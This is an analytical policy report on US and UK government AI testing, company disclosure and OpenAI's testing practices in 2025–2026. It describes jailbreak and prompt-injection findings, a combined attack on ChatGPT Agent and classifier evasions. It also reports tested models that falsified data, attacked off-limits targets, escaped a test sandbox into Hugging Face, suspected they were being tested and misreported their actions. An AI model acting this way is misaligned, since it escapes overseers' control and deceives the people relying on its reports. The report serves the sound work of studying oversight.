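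NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four US models on 19 benchmarks. The best US model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on US models to follow hidden instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Lutnick said "American AI dominates" in his comment on the evaluation.

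Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model scored 40% on a set of cybersecurity challenges, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5, but scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English.

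By the spring of 2026 CAISI had a way to combine such scores into a single measure of ability. It borrowed the method, item response theory, from school examinations, where a hard question tells you more about a strong student than an easy one does. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated the levels of model ability and test difficulty that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It put ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) places that model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, a gap that makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

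CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On a public set of science questions, the model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, the model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can't tune a model to a test they have never seen, which is a good reason to give PortBench weight. CAISI had also committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

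Even so, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the centre probably had a political agenda. CAISI's chart showed the gap between US and Chinese models widening, while an independent index showed it holding roughly steady. The suspicion is reasonable, given CAISI's instructions and Lutnick's remarks. But CAISI also published results that fit poorly with a story of American dominance. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. In July 2026, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated another Chinese model as capable overall as a US model only six months older.

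The partnership with the UK continued that July, when CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's next major model, on a simulated attack against a company network. The model completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. This kind of warning is useful to network defenders because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

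### Flaws that government testers found and companies fixed

On 12 September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described product changes that followed from government testing. These accounts are the best public evidence that the tests changed anything.

In the clearest case, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and visits websites on a person's behalf. In some circumstances, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's staff first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then got past those protections by combining ordinary software weaknesses with a technique for misleading the AI. The combined attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the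 flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, but it red-teamed the released version, which customers were already using. The case is good evidence for the value of continued testing by people who know a system well, and weaker evidence for the value of a short test before release.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer and covered protections against biological misuse. Starting in May 2025, UK AISI's staff attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. The testers had access to OpenAI's internal policies, the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and models that lacked some safeguards. OpenAI also turned off the system that would normally have banned their accounts. The testers sent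 in more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded with software fixes, better enforcement of its policies and extra training for the filters that screen for dangerous content. By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports similar findings about the company's classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for attempts to misuse a model. Government testers found several ways, some before release and some after, to disguise harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic patched specific weaknesses and, in response to one attack, redesigned the safeguard's basic structure to resist that whole class of attacks. The company does not say which discoveries were CAISI's and which were UK AISI's.

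Anthropic also built a classifier for dangerous nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Officials helped to design this safeguard rather than testing an existing one for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company was already using the classifier on real conversations with Claude.

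Both companies had reasons to praise their government partners, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) adds little independent support for their accounts because it mostly pointed readers to the companies' own posts. But the accounts are specific, and a company gains little from inventing security holes in its own product. It is harder to know whether someone else would have found the same flaws. OpenAI's other safeguard testing for biological misuse took more than 5,000 hours and might have found some of the weaknesses that UK AISI reported. Other testers seem less likely to have found the ChatGPT Agent flaws soon, since exploiting them required both cybersecurity and AI expertise.

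No law required any of this work. The 2023 order contributed indirectly, because the institute grew out of it and signed its first agreements while the order was in force. But CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent flaws in July 2025, six months after President Trump revoked the order, and the UK testers also worked without a testing mandate. The work depended on both governments employing people who could do the tests and on the companies giving them access.

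### What continued after the revocation

Testing clearly continued, and probably grew. NIST reported a total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that companies had not yet released. It also kept publishing technical guidance, including a document on the statistics of model evaluations and another on monitoring AI systems after release. Tom's Hardware judged that the centre's core work stayed largely the same under its new name.

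Outsiders can examine only a small part of this testing. By early May 2026, five evaluations had been published, including the two joint tests and the evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi models, which leaves at least 35 without a public report. If NIST's count covers only models tested under the agreements, the published share is even smaller. NIST has not broken the total down by company, by year, or by whether testing came before or after release. Some evaluations may have been extensive and others a few days' work. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a newsletter item on the May agreements, the administration had not disclosed their terms, so outsiders don't know what a company must hand over or how much notice it has to give.

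CAISI had no power to stop a release. It also had no permanent basis in law, so a later commerce secretary could close it or change its mission as quickly as Lutnick had renamed it. In their accounts from September 2025, the companies described fixing flaws but did not mention holding back a model because of a government test. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from July 2026, argued that US vetting had little influence on what happened to models. It cited recent OpenAI and Anthropic system cards, which listed flaws found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. That is a reason to doubt CAISI's influence, though a company might leave out a CAISI finding because it was classified or because CAISI had asked it to.

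The announcement of the three new agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website later in May. The page first showed an error message, then redirected to CAISI's general site. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, relaying a Reuters report, found no official explanation and cautioned that the deletion did not mean the testing had stopped. NIST had also published the announcement, so the text was not lost.

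In June, while the administration was carrying out the 2026 order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish again. The pause was either short or incomplete, since the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. In August, Representative Ro Khanna complained to Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the AI Action Plan had specifically asked for them, and asked him to justify the removal of the web page and the block on reports (Khanna, 2026).

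## Did companies disclose more under the order and less after its revocation?

The best-known measure of openness among AI developers rose while the 2023 order was in force and fell after President Trump revoked it, but changes in how it was compiled probably explain most of the rise and fall. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, the average company scored 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. The researchers changed how they gathered information before the 2024 scores, and which companies and questions they included before the 2025 scores. In the spring of 2025, Google and OpenAI also released important models without the safety reports that usually came with them, though companies had published safety reports late while the order was in force.

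Public disclosure is an indirect measure of the order's effect, because the order required companies to report confidentially to the government but did not require them to publish anything. The order could have either increased or reduced publication. A company that had already written up its red-team results for officials could publish a version with little extra work, or it could decide that telling the government was enough.

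Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential. They add that public documents rarely give precise test conditions or enough detail to show whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

### Sixteen companies at the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues split the eight voluntary commitments of July 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording. Two researchers separately searched each of the 16 signatories' own public documents for evidence. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The team stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, less than three weeks before the revocation.

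The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%. The results that bear most directly on testing were mostly lower than the overall average:

| Public evidence that the company... | Result |
|---|---|
| reported its model's capabilities | 16 of 16 companies |
| red-teamed with outside experts | 8 of 16 |
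| red-teamed with its own staff | 7 of 16 |
| reported safety evaluations | 5 of 16 |
| covered every risk area named in the red-teaming commitment | 2 of 16 |
| shared non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |

Companies averaged 35% on the whole red-teaming commitment. The five companies that reported safety evaluations were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Of these, only Anthropic and OpenAI also got the point for publishing the adversarial tests they used to decide whether a model was fit for release.

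Protection of model weights had the lowest average score of any commitment, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The average is 23% in the paper's tables, where the software company Palantir has full marks instead of the zero reported in the text.) The low scores are hard to interpret because a company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves.

A more serious problem is that the indicator on sharing information with government, the one closest to the order's own duty, could not detect whether companies were complying. Wang and colleagues gave credit only to OpenAI and Anthropic, for their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. A company that sent its red-team results to the Commerce Department under the order would have received no credit unless it also told the public.

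The study also measured disclosure only once, so it can't show whether disclosure had grown since 2023. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%, though both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better, which is consistent with the view that leading companies were doing much of this before governments asked.

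### Why the index rose in 2024

The Foundation Model Transparency Index allows comparison over time. A company gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model, from training data and energy use to risk tests and rules for users. Most of the points are unrelated to safety testing.

The first edition of the index covered ten companies, and Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported top scores between 47 and 54. This edition is a convenient baseline because it came out in the same month as the order. The researchers searched for public information themselves and then let companies contest the scores.

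For the second edition, seven months later, the researchers kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Fourteen companies submitted them. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If all of these disclosures earned points, the average score without them would have been about 41 instead of 58, only four points above the first edition's average.

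The public benefited from the new information, but companies released it because a university team asked for it. Most of it concerned the human labour used to prepare training data, the computation used for training, and usage policies. Any effect of the order would more plausibly appear in what companies published about dangerous capabilities.

### How much of the 2025 fall was real

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 100 indicators, of which 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and only nine were unchanged. Some indicators became stricter. For example, a company had previously earned a point for clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to improve, so a company that published the same information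 as the year before could lose the point.

Participation also fell. In 2024, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The seven companies that agreed in 2025 averaged 54 points. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, and those companies averaged 25. Some of this gap arose because companies can reveal facts that outsiders can't find, and some probably arose because secretive companies are less likely to participate.

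The companies changed too. Four were new to the index: the Chinese developers DeepSeek (32 points) and Alibaba (26), and the US companies xAI and Midjourney (14 each). The 2025 average was 40.69 before rounding, so their effect is easy to calculate:

13 × 40.69 = 529 points in total

529 − (32 + 26 + 14 + 14) = 443 points for the other nine companies

443 ÷ 9 = 49.2 points on average

The newcomers therefore lowered the average by about 8.5 points, roughly half of the 17 points lost since 2024. Some of the remainder comes from the five companies that the researchers scored in 2024 but not in 2025, which had done better than average. The individual scores and year-on-year changes that the researchers published make it possible to follow the same companies across both years:

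| Group | 2024 average | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 58 | 41 |
| The nine companies scored in both years | about 55 | 49 |
| Of these nine: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | 50 | 38 |
| Of these nine: AI21 Labs, IBM, Mistral, Writer | about 62 | 63 |

Scores for the same nine companies fell by about six points, not 17, and the stricter indicators may account for all of that drop. The drop is also smaller than the rise of almost ten points in the average score during the 2025 edition, when companies corrected or added to the researchers' first findings.

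The last two rows of the table separate the five large US developers, which the order's compute threshold was most likely to affect, from the other four companies. The five lost 11 points on average, while the average for the other four hardly changed. This is a crude comparison of companies inside and outside a rule, and it gives only weak support to the idea that the revocation mattered, because the groups are so small. In the second group, IBM gained 31 points and the French company Mistral lost 37, so removing either would change the average substantially. Meta alone lost 29 points, more than half of the first group's net loss.

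Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training dataset. A year later neither company disclosed this information. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, but not in Llama 4. Wan and colleagues connect such changes to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. That explanation fits these examples better than the revocation does, since the order never required companies to publish any of this.

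According to the 2025 index, 12 of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests.

Disclosure about the security of model weights, by contrast, probably increased after the revocation. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protected the weights from theft, compared with five of 16 in the study by Wang and colleagues. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues report that their index prompted some of the new disclosures. They requested the information but had no legal power to require it.

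A 2026 edition does not seem to have appeared. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (October 2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, still treated the third edition as the latest.

### Late and missing safety reports in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model, but published no model card with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed to three sets of promises the company appeared to have broken: the White House commitments of July 2023, the G7 code of conduct of October 2023, and the Seoul commitments of May 2024. On 2 April a spokesperson told them that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that documentation was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether British or US government testers had examined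 the model.

The card appeared on 16 April, about three weeks after the release, and was six pages long. Google told Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". It said that this version was only a preview, and that it planned to publish one detailed technical report for each family of models once the finished version was generally available. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, noted that Google, unlike its rivals, published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage.

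This is a weak defence. People could already use the preview through several Google services, and the company was making it widely available to US college students. The July 2023 commitments applied to significant public releases and made no exception for previews. If a developer can label a widely used model "experimental", it can postpone its safety report indefinitely.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that the delay might mean Google had not finished its safety tests, or that it had finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the full release. Only the first explanation would mean that Google had tested less before release, rather than just disclosed less. Google's statement of 2 April favours the second explanation, but the company did not tell Fortune whether its earlier tests had covered dangerous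 capabilities.

Google promised separate reports on dangerous-capability tests, including one "coming soon", in the original version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). On 9 May, Google removed the mention of those reports from the card's introduction but kept the promise of a detailed technical report. British lawmakers later scrutinized the delay, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

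OpenAI also had two lapses. Early in 2025 it launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, but didn't publish the system card until weeks later. On 14 April it released GPT-4.1 with no system card at all. A spokesperson explained to TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (excerpted in AllSides, 2025). OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, beat it on many benchmarks. Two days after GPT-4.1, the company released two such models, o3 and o4-mini, with a safety report.

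But OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that GPT-4o's full safety evaluation had found some risks, all below the level at which OpenAI would have withheld the model. Without a report on GPT-4.1, outsiders could not tell whether the newer model had crossed that level.

The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than the "current" industry frontier, so whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on what "current" means. The commitments covered GPT-4.1 if the word refers to July 2023, but not if it refers to the date of each release, because stronger models were already on sale when GPT-4.1 came out. The second reading would exempt many popular models, since companies often release cheaper models that are weaker than their best. Wang and colleagues had criticised the commitments for this kind of vagueness.

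Meta published a model card for Llama 4 that April. Experts criticised it as too short and lacking detail, much as they had criticised Google's, and Meta never followed it with a technical report.

### Lapses under the order, and later practice

None of the companies mentioned the revocation in their explanations, and it had not ended any duty to publish. If it contributed to these lapses, it probably did so by changing what companies thought the government expected of them. Nolan and Kahn raised this possibility, noting that the new administration had promised lighter regulation and that Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit in February that policies favouring growth should come before safety. They also described growing rivalry between the companies, which would have had the same effect under any president.

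The best evidence that the revocation didn't have a large effect is that similar lapses happened before it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, while the order was in force, but did not publish the model's system card until August. That delay of almost three months was much longer than the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google's reporting had also lapsed before the revocation. In April 2025, All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reported that Google's most recent model card, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, was more than a year old and that Gemini 2.0 Flash had none. Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash experimentally in December 2024, before the revocation, and generally in February 2025, after it. Google therefore published no new model card during at least the last nine months of the order, and its practice of releasing experimental models first and documenting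 them later began before President Trump took office.

The gaps of spring 2025 also did not lead to a lasting decline in disclosure. Google DeepMind's own list, *Model cards*, dates the card for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 15 April 2025 and the one for Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025, the day that model came out. OpenAI published its *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) the same month, even though the safeguards were largely the same as for GPT-5. By July 2026 it was issuing cards for more specialised products, such as the voice models in its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026).

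The companies resumed regular publication without a federal requirement, but they may not have done so entirely by choice. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California enacted its transparency law the following month. Public criticism of the missing reports could also have been enough to prompt publication, at least for Google, which published the Gemini 2.0 Flash card within two weeks of press reports that it was missing.

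## Did companies change how long and how thoroughly they tested?

A company can publish a system card on time and still rush the tests it describes. Most of the public evidence on testing time concerns OpenAI. In April 2025, about three months after the revocation, its testers described a sharp cut in the time they were given. OpenAI has since added new kinds of tests, but one of its outside testers had only three days with a major model in 2026. The testers blamed competition for the cut, and the company dates its stricter requirements from a security incident in July 2026. Neither explanation involves a government mandate.

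### Days instead of months

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing, and that its staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to assess new models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* put some of these periods at less than a week. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* quoted a tester who recalled that testing was more thorough when the technology was less important.

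The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compared the few days available for testing o3 with the six months for GPT-4. That comparison probably exaggerates the change, because OpenAI spent part of the six months retraining GPT-4. Even so, a few days is a short time to test a frontier model.

Critics also objected to OpenAI's testing methods. The company had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests can involve fine-tuning a model on purpose-made data to see how dangerous it could become. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done such fine-tuning only with older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that the safety report on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for anything newer. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing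 "checkpoints", versions of a model saved while the company is still developing it. If the company changes the model after testing, the public gets a version that nobody has tested.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It had automated many of its tests and said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also pointed out that no agreed standard required fine-tuning, and said it documented its methods openly. OpenAI thus explained how testing could be faster without being worse, but in this reply it did not dispute that some testers had only days.

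The eight people's accounts are good evidence that testers were given less time, since testers know how long they had. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI's testing as a whole, because an outside tester may not know what automated tests the company ran elsewhere, and people unhappy with a process are more likely to talk to a journalist. The accounts also don't show whether the cut followed the January 2025 revocation, since "recently" could mean before or after it.

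The sources said OpenAI sped up testing to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The 2023 order had set no minimum testing time, so revoking it removed no legal obstacle to a faster schedule. At most, the revocation may have made OpenAI worry less about how rushed testing would look to officials.

### Outside testing from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Outside testers leave a better record of how long they tested and what access they had than a company's own staff do. The table compares five OpenAI models with one from Anthropic. The details for o3 come from press accounts of the Financial Times story, and those for the newest model come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

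| Model | Outside testers | Risk areas they covered | Time they had | Version they tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | ARC and more than 50 individual experts | biology, chemistry, nuclear, cybersecurity, self-replication | OpenAI began recruiting experts seven months before release | early versions; ARC never had the released one |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | US and UK institutes | biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, safeguards | under eight weeks, if access began with Anthropic's agreement | pre-release |
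| o1, December 2024 | US and UK institutes | biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development | at most about three months, on the same assumption | pre-release, with trouble using tools |
| o3, April 2025 | groups the press accounts do not name | not itemised | days, according to testers | near final, according to OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | UK AISI, among others | safeguards against biological misuse | about three months | prototypes of the safeguards |
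| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and four unnamed firms | biology, cybersecurity, alignment, monitoring, safeguards | three days for Apollo; "limited" for UK AISI | near final for Apollo; pre-release for SecureBio |

The order does not seem to have widened the range of dangers that OpenAI tested for. GPT-4's testers had already touched on all four topics in the order's interim reporting duty. The main change by late 2024 was that two government institutes were examining models before release. The order helped create the American one.

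The range of testing did not clearly shrink after the revocation either. OpenAI dropped its tests for persuasion in April 2025, but five named outside bodies still tested GPT-6 Astra across biology, cybersecurity and alignment. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage by AI systems, SecureBio studies catastrophic biological risks, and Irregular and Gray Swan specialise in security. The fifth, UK AISI, is the only government body that OpenAI credits. OpenAI had promised before the release to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing the model, so a US agency may have taken part without being mentioned in the card.

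Testing time varied more between testers than between political periods. Four months after the complaints about o3, UK AISI finished about three months of work on GPT-5's safeguards. A year later, Apollo had three days. Whether OpenAI's models are tested for days or for months therefore depends on the tester. OpenAI's record alone can't establish an industry trend, though the Sonnet test suggests that testing could last several weeks at Anthropic too.

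The subjects of the tests did change a great deal. In 2023 OpenAI mostly tested what GPT-4 would tell people or could do when asked. The 2026 system card still covers this, in three formal categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), but it also has long sections on whether the model obeys limits on its authority and whether monitoring systems would catch it if it didn't.

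The dates and documents show that OpenAI added one of these tests because of an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident involved difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges. OpenAI's researchers then took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second, off-limits target in the surrounding software. At its highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

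### More tests, but not always more time

Apollo's work on GPT-6 Astra supports Heidecke's argument that automation can make up for a short schedule. In one test, the model worked on a simulated research project about the welfare of AI models, and Apollo checked whether it falsified data. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. A tester who did only 100 runs would have had about a 16% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.9983¹⁰⁰). Apollo also did 20,000 control runs, in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and found no false labels.

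All of that happened within three days, and Apollo could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning in about half of the samples that it might be in a test. Because the model suspected this so often and the time was so short, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Another 10,000 runs of the same test wouldn't have helped much. Apollo would have needed time to build more convincing situations.

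UK AISI faced a similar limit. It put the model in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. UK AISI could not tell how much of this behaviour was due to the model guessing that the targets were fake, and it was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the results. It also did not finish testing whether the model could evade monitoring while working as an agent. More time might have closed these gaps.

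Some tests have also become longer because models can work for longer. In one internal OpenAI assessment, GPT-6 Astra spent 29 hours finding unknown flaws in a web browser and building a working attack. Experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Those 41 hours would fill more than half of a three-day testing period.

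A shorter testing period can still include far more testing, because automated tests can run on many chips at once. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip. A thousand A100s would finish that work in just over eight days. Adding chips doesn't speed up the human work of noticing that a result looks odd and designing another test to explain it as much.

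The 2025 complaint about fine-tuning has been only partly addressed. For its most demanding biology tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-6 Astra, one that does not refuse dangerous requests. The ordinary model scored 63% on one set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, or 90% if refusals were counted as correct. A helpful-only model avoids much of this distortion, but it hasn't necessarily had extra training in the dangerous subject, as a determined attacker's version might. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that further fine-tuning could bring out abilities its tests missed.

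### The April 2025 change to OpenAI's framework

Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI updated its safety framework, which it calls the Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described several changes that loosened it:

- OpenAI would no longer test models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models.
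- The framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, according to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher.
- OpenAI would consider releasing a model it rated "high risk" if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. Before, it had said it would release nothing above "medium".
- If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements.

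Some experts praised the update's clearer risk categories and its attention to newer dangers, such as models that evade safeguards. Adler was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework at all, since nothing strictly required it to.

A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, thought it reasonable to leave persuasion to the terms of service, because it is hard to measure before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects deepfakes, called the downgrade a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. The researcher is right that persuasion is hard to measure, but monitoring can find a propaganda campaign only after it has begun.

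The clause about rivals drew the harshest criticism. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took it as proof that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. The argument for the clause is that one company's restraint protects few people if a dangerous capability is already available from someone else. But the clause also gives the least careful developer influence over everyone else's standards, and if several companies adopt similar language, each can point to another as its reason for relaxing. A law that required the same safeguards from every developer would largely remove this excuse, but the 2023 order required no safeguards.

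The revocation does not seem to explain the update, which came twelve weeks later. The order's interim terms required reports on four topics, and persuasion was not one of them, so OpenAI could have dropped its persuasion tests while the order was in force and still complied. The stated trigger for the clause on rivals is competition. A similar change was under way in Europe, where binding rules were only months off. According to Goldman and Kahn, the latest draft of the code of practice for the EU's AI Act had changed testing for disinformation risks from mandatory to a voluntary consideration, which annoyed some members of the European Parliament.

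OpenAI was revising the framework again by August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the rewrite followed signs that GPT-6 Astra was close to "Critical", the framework's highest threshold for cyber ability. Outsiders have reason to be suspicious when a company rewrites its limits just as a model approaches them, but OpenAI also accepted new monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead. In September, OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and released it with extra safeguards.

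### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. On 28 September it confirmed that it had shelved the release, after the Wall Street Journal first reported the decision. Saachi Jain, by then the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on keeping to what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

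GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, but it sometimes misreported its actions and tried to use outside tools even when that could be unsafe. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the press accounts don't identify. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* called the cancellation a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

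This is strong evidence that a company's own tests can stop a release, but it doesn't show that every bad result will. Earlier that month, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but released the model because it judged it better aligned overall. Commercial motives may also have contributed to the decision to wait this time. Customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, and with GPT-6 Astra already on sale, OpenAI was under less pressure to hurry.

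OpenAI presents the decision as part of a wider change. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company also asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, and it has begun to write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use). Much of the testing now happens before OpenAI's own staff can use a model freely. The length of the final test before release is therefore a less complete measure of thoroughness than it was in 2023.

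Training slowed as well. In August OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller tests.

### Was a government duty behind any of this?

Press accounts of the GPT-6.1 Astra decision mention no government test or legal requirement. OpenAI attributes its stricter safeguards to the Hugging Face incident. It has an interest in presenting caution as its own choice, but the order of events supports its account. The incident happened in July, OpenAI had paused training and tightened monitoring by August, and it shelved the release in September.

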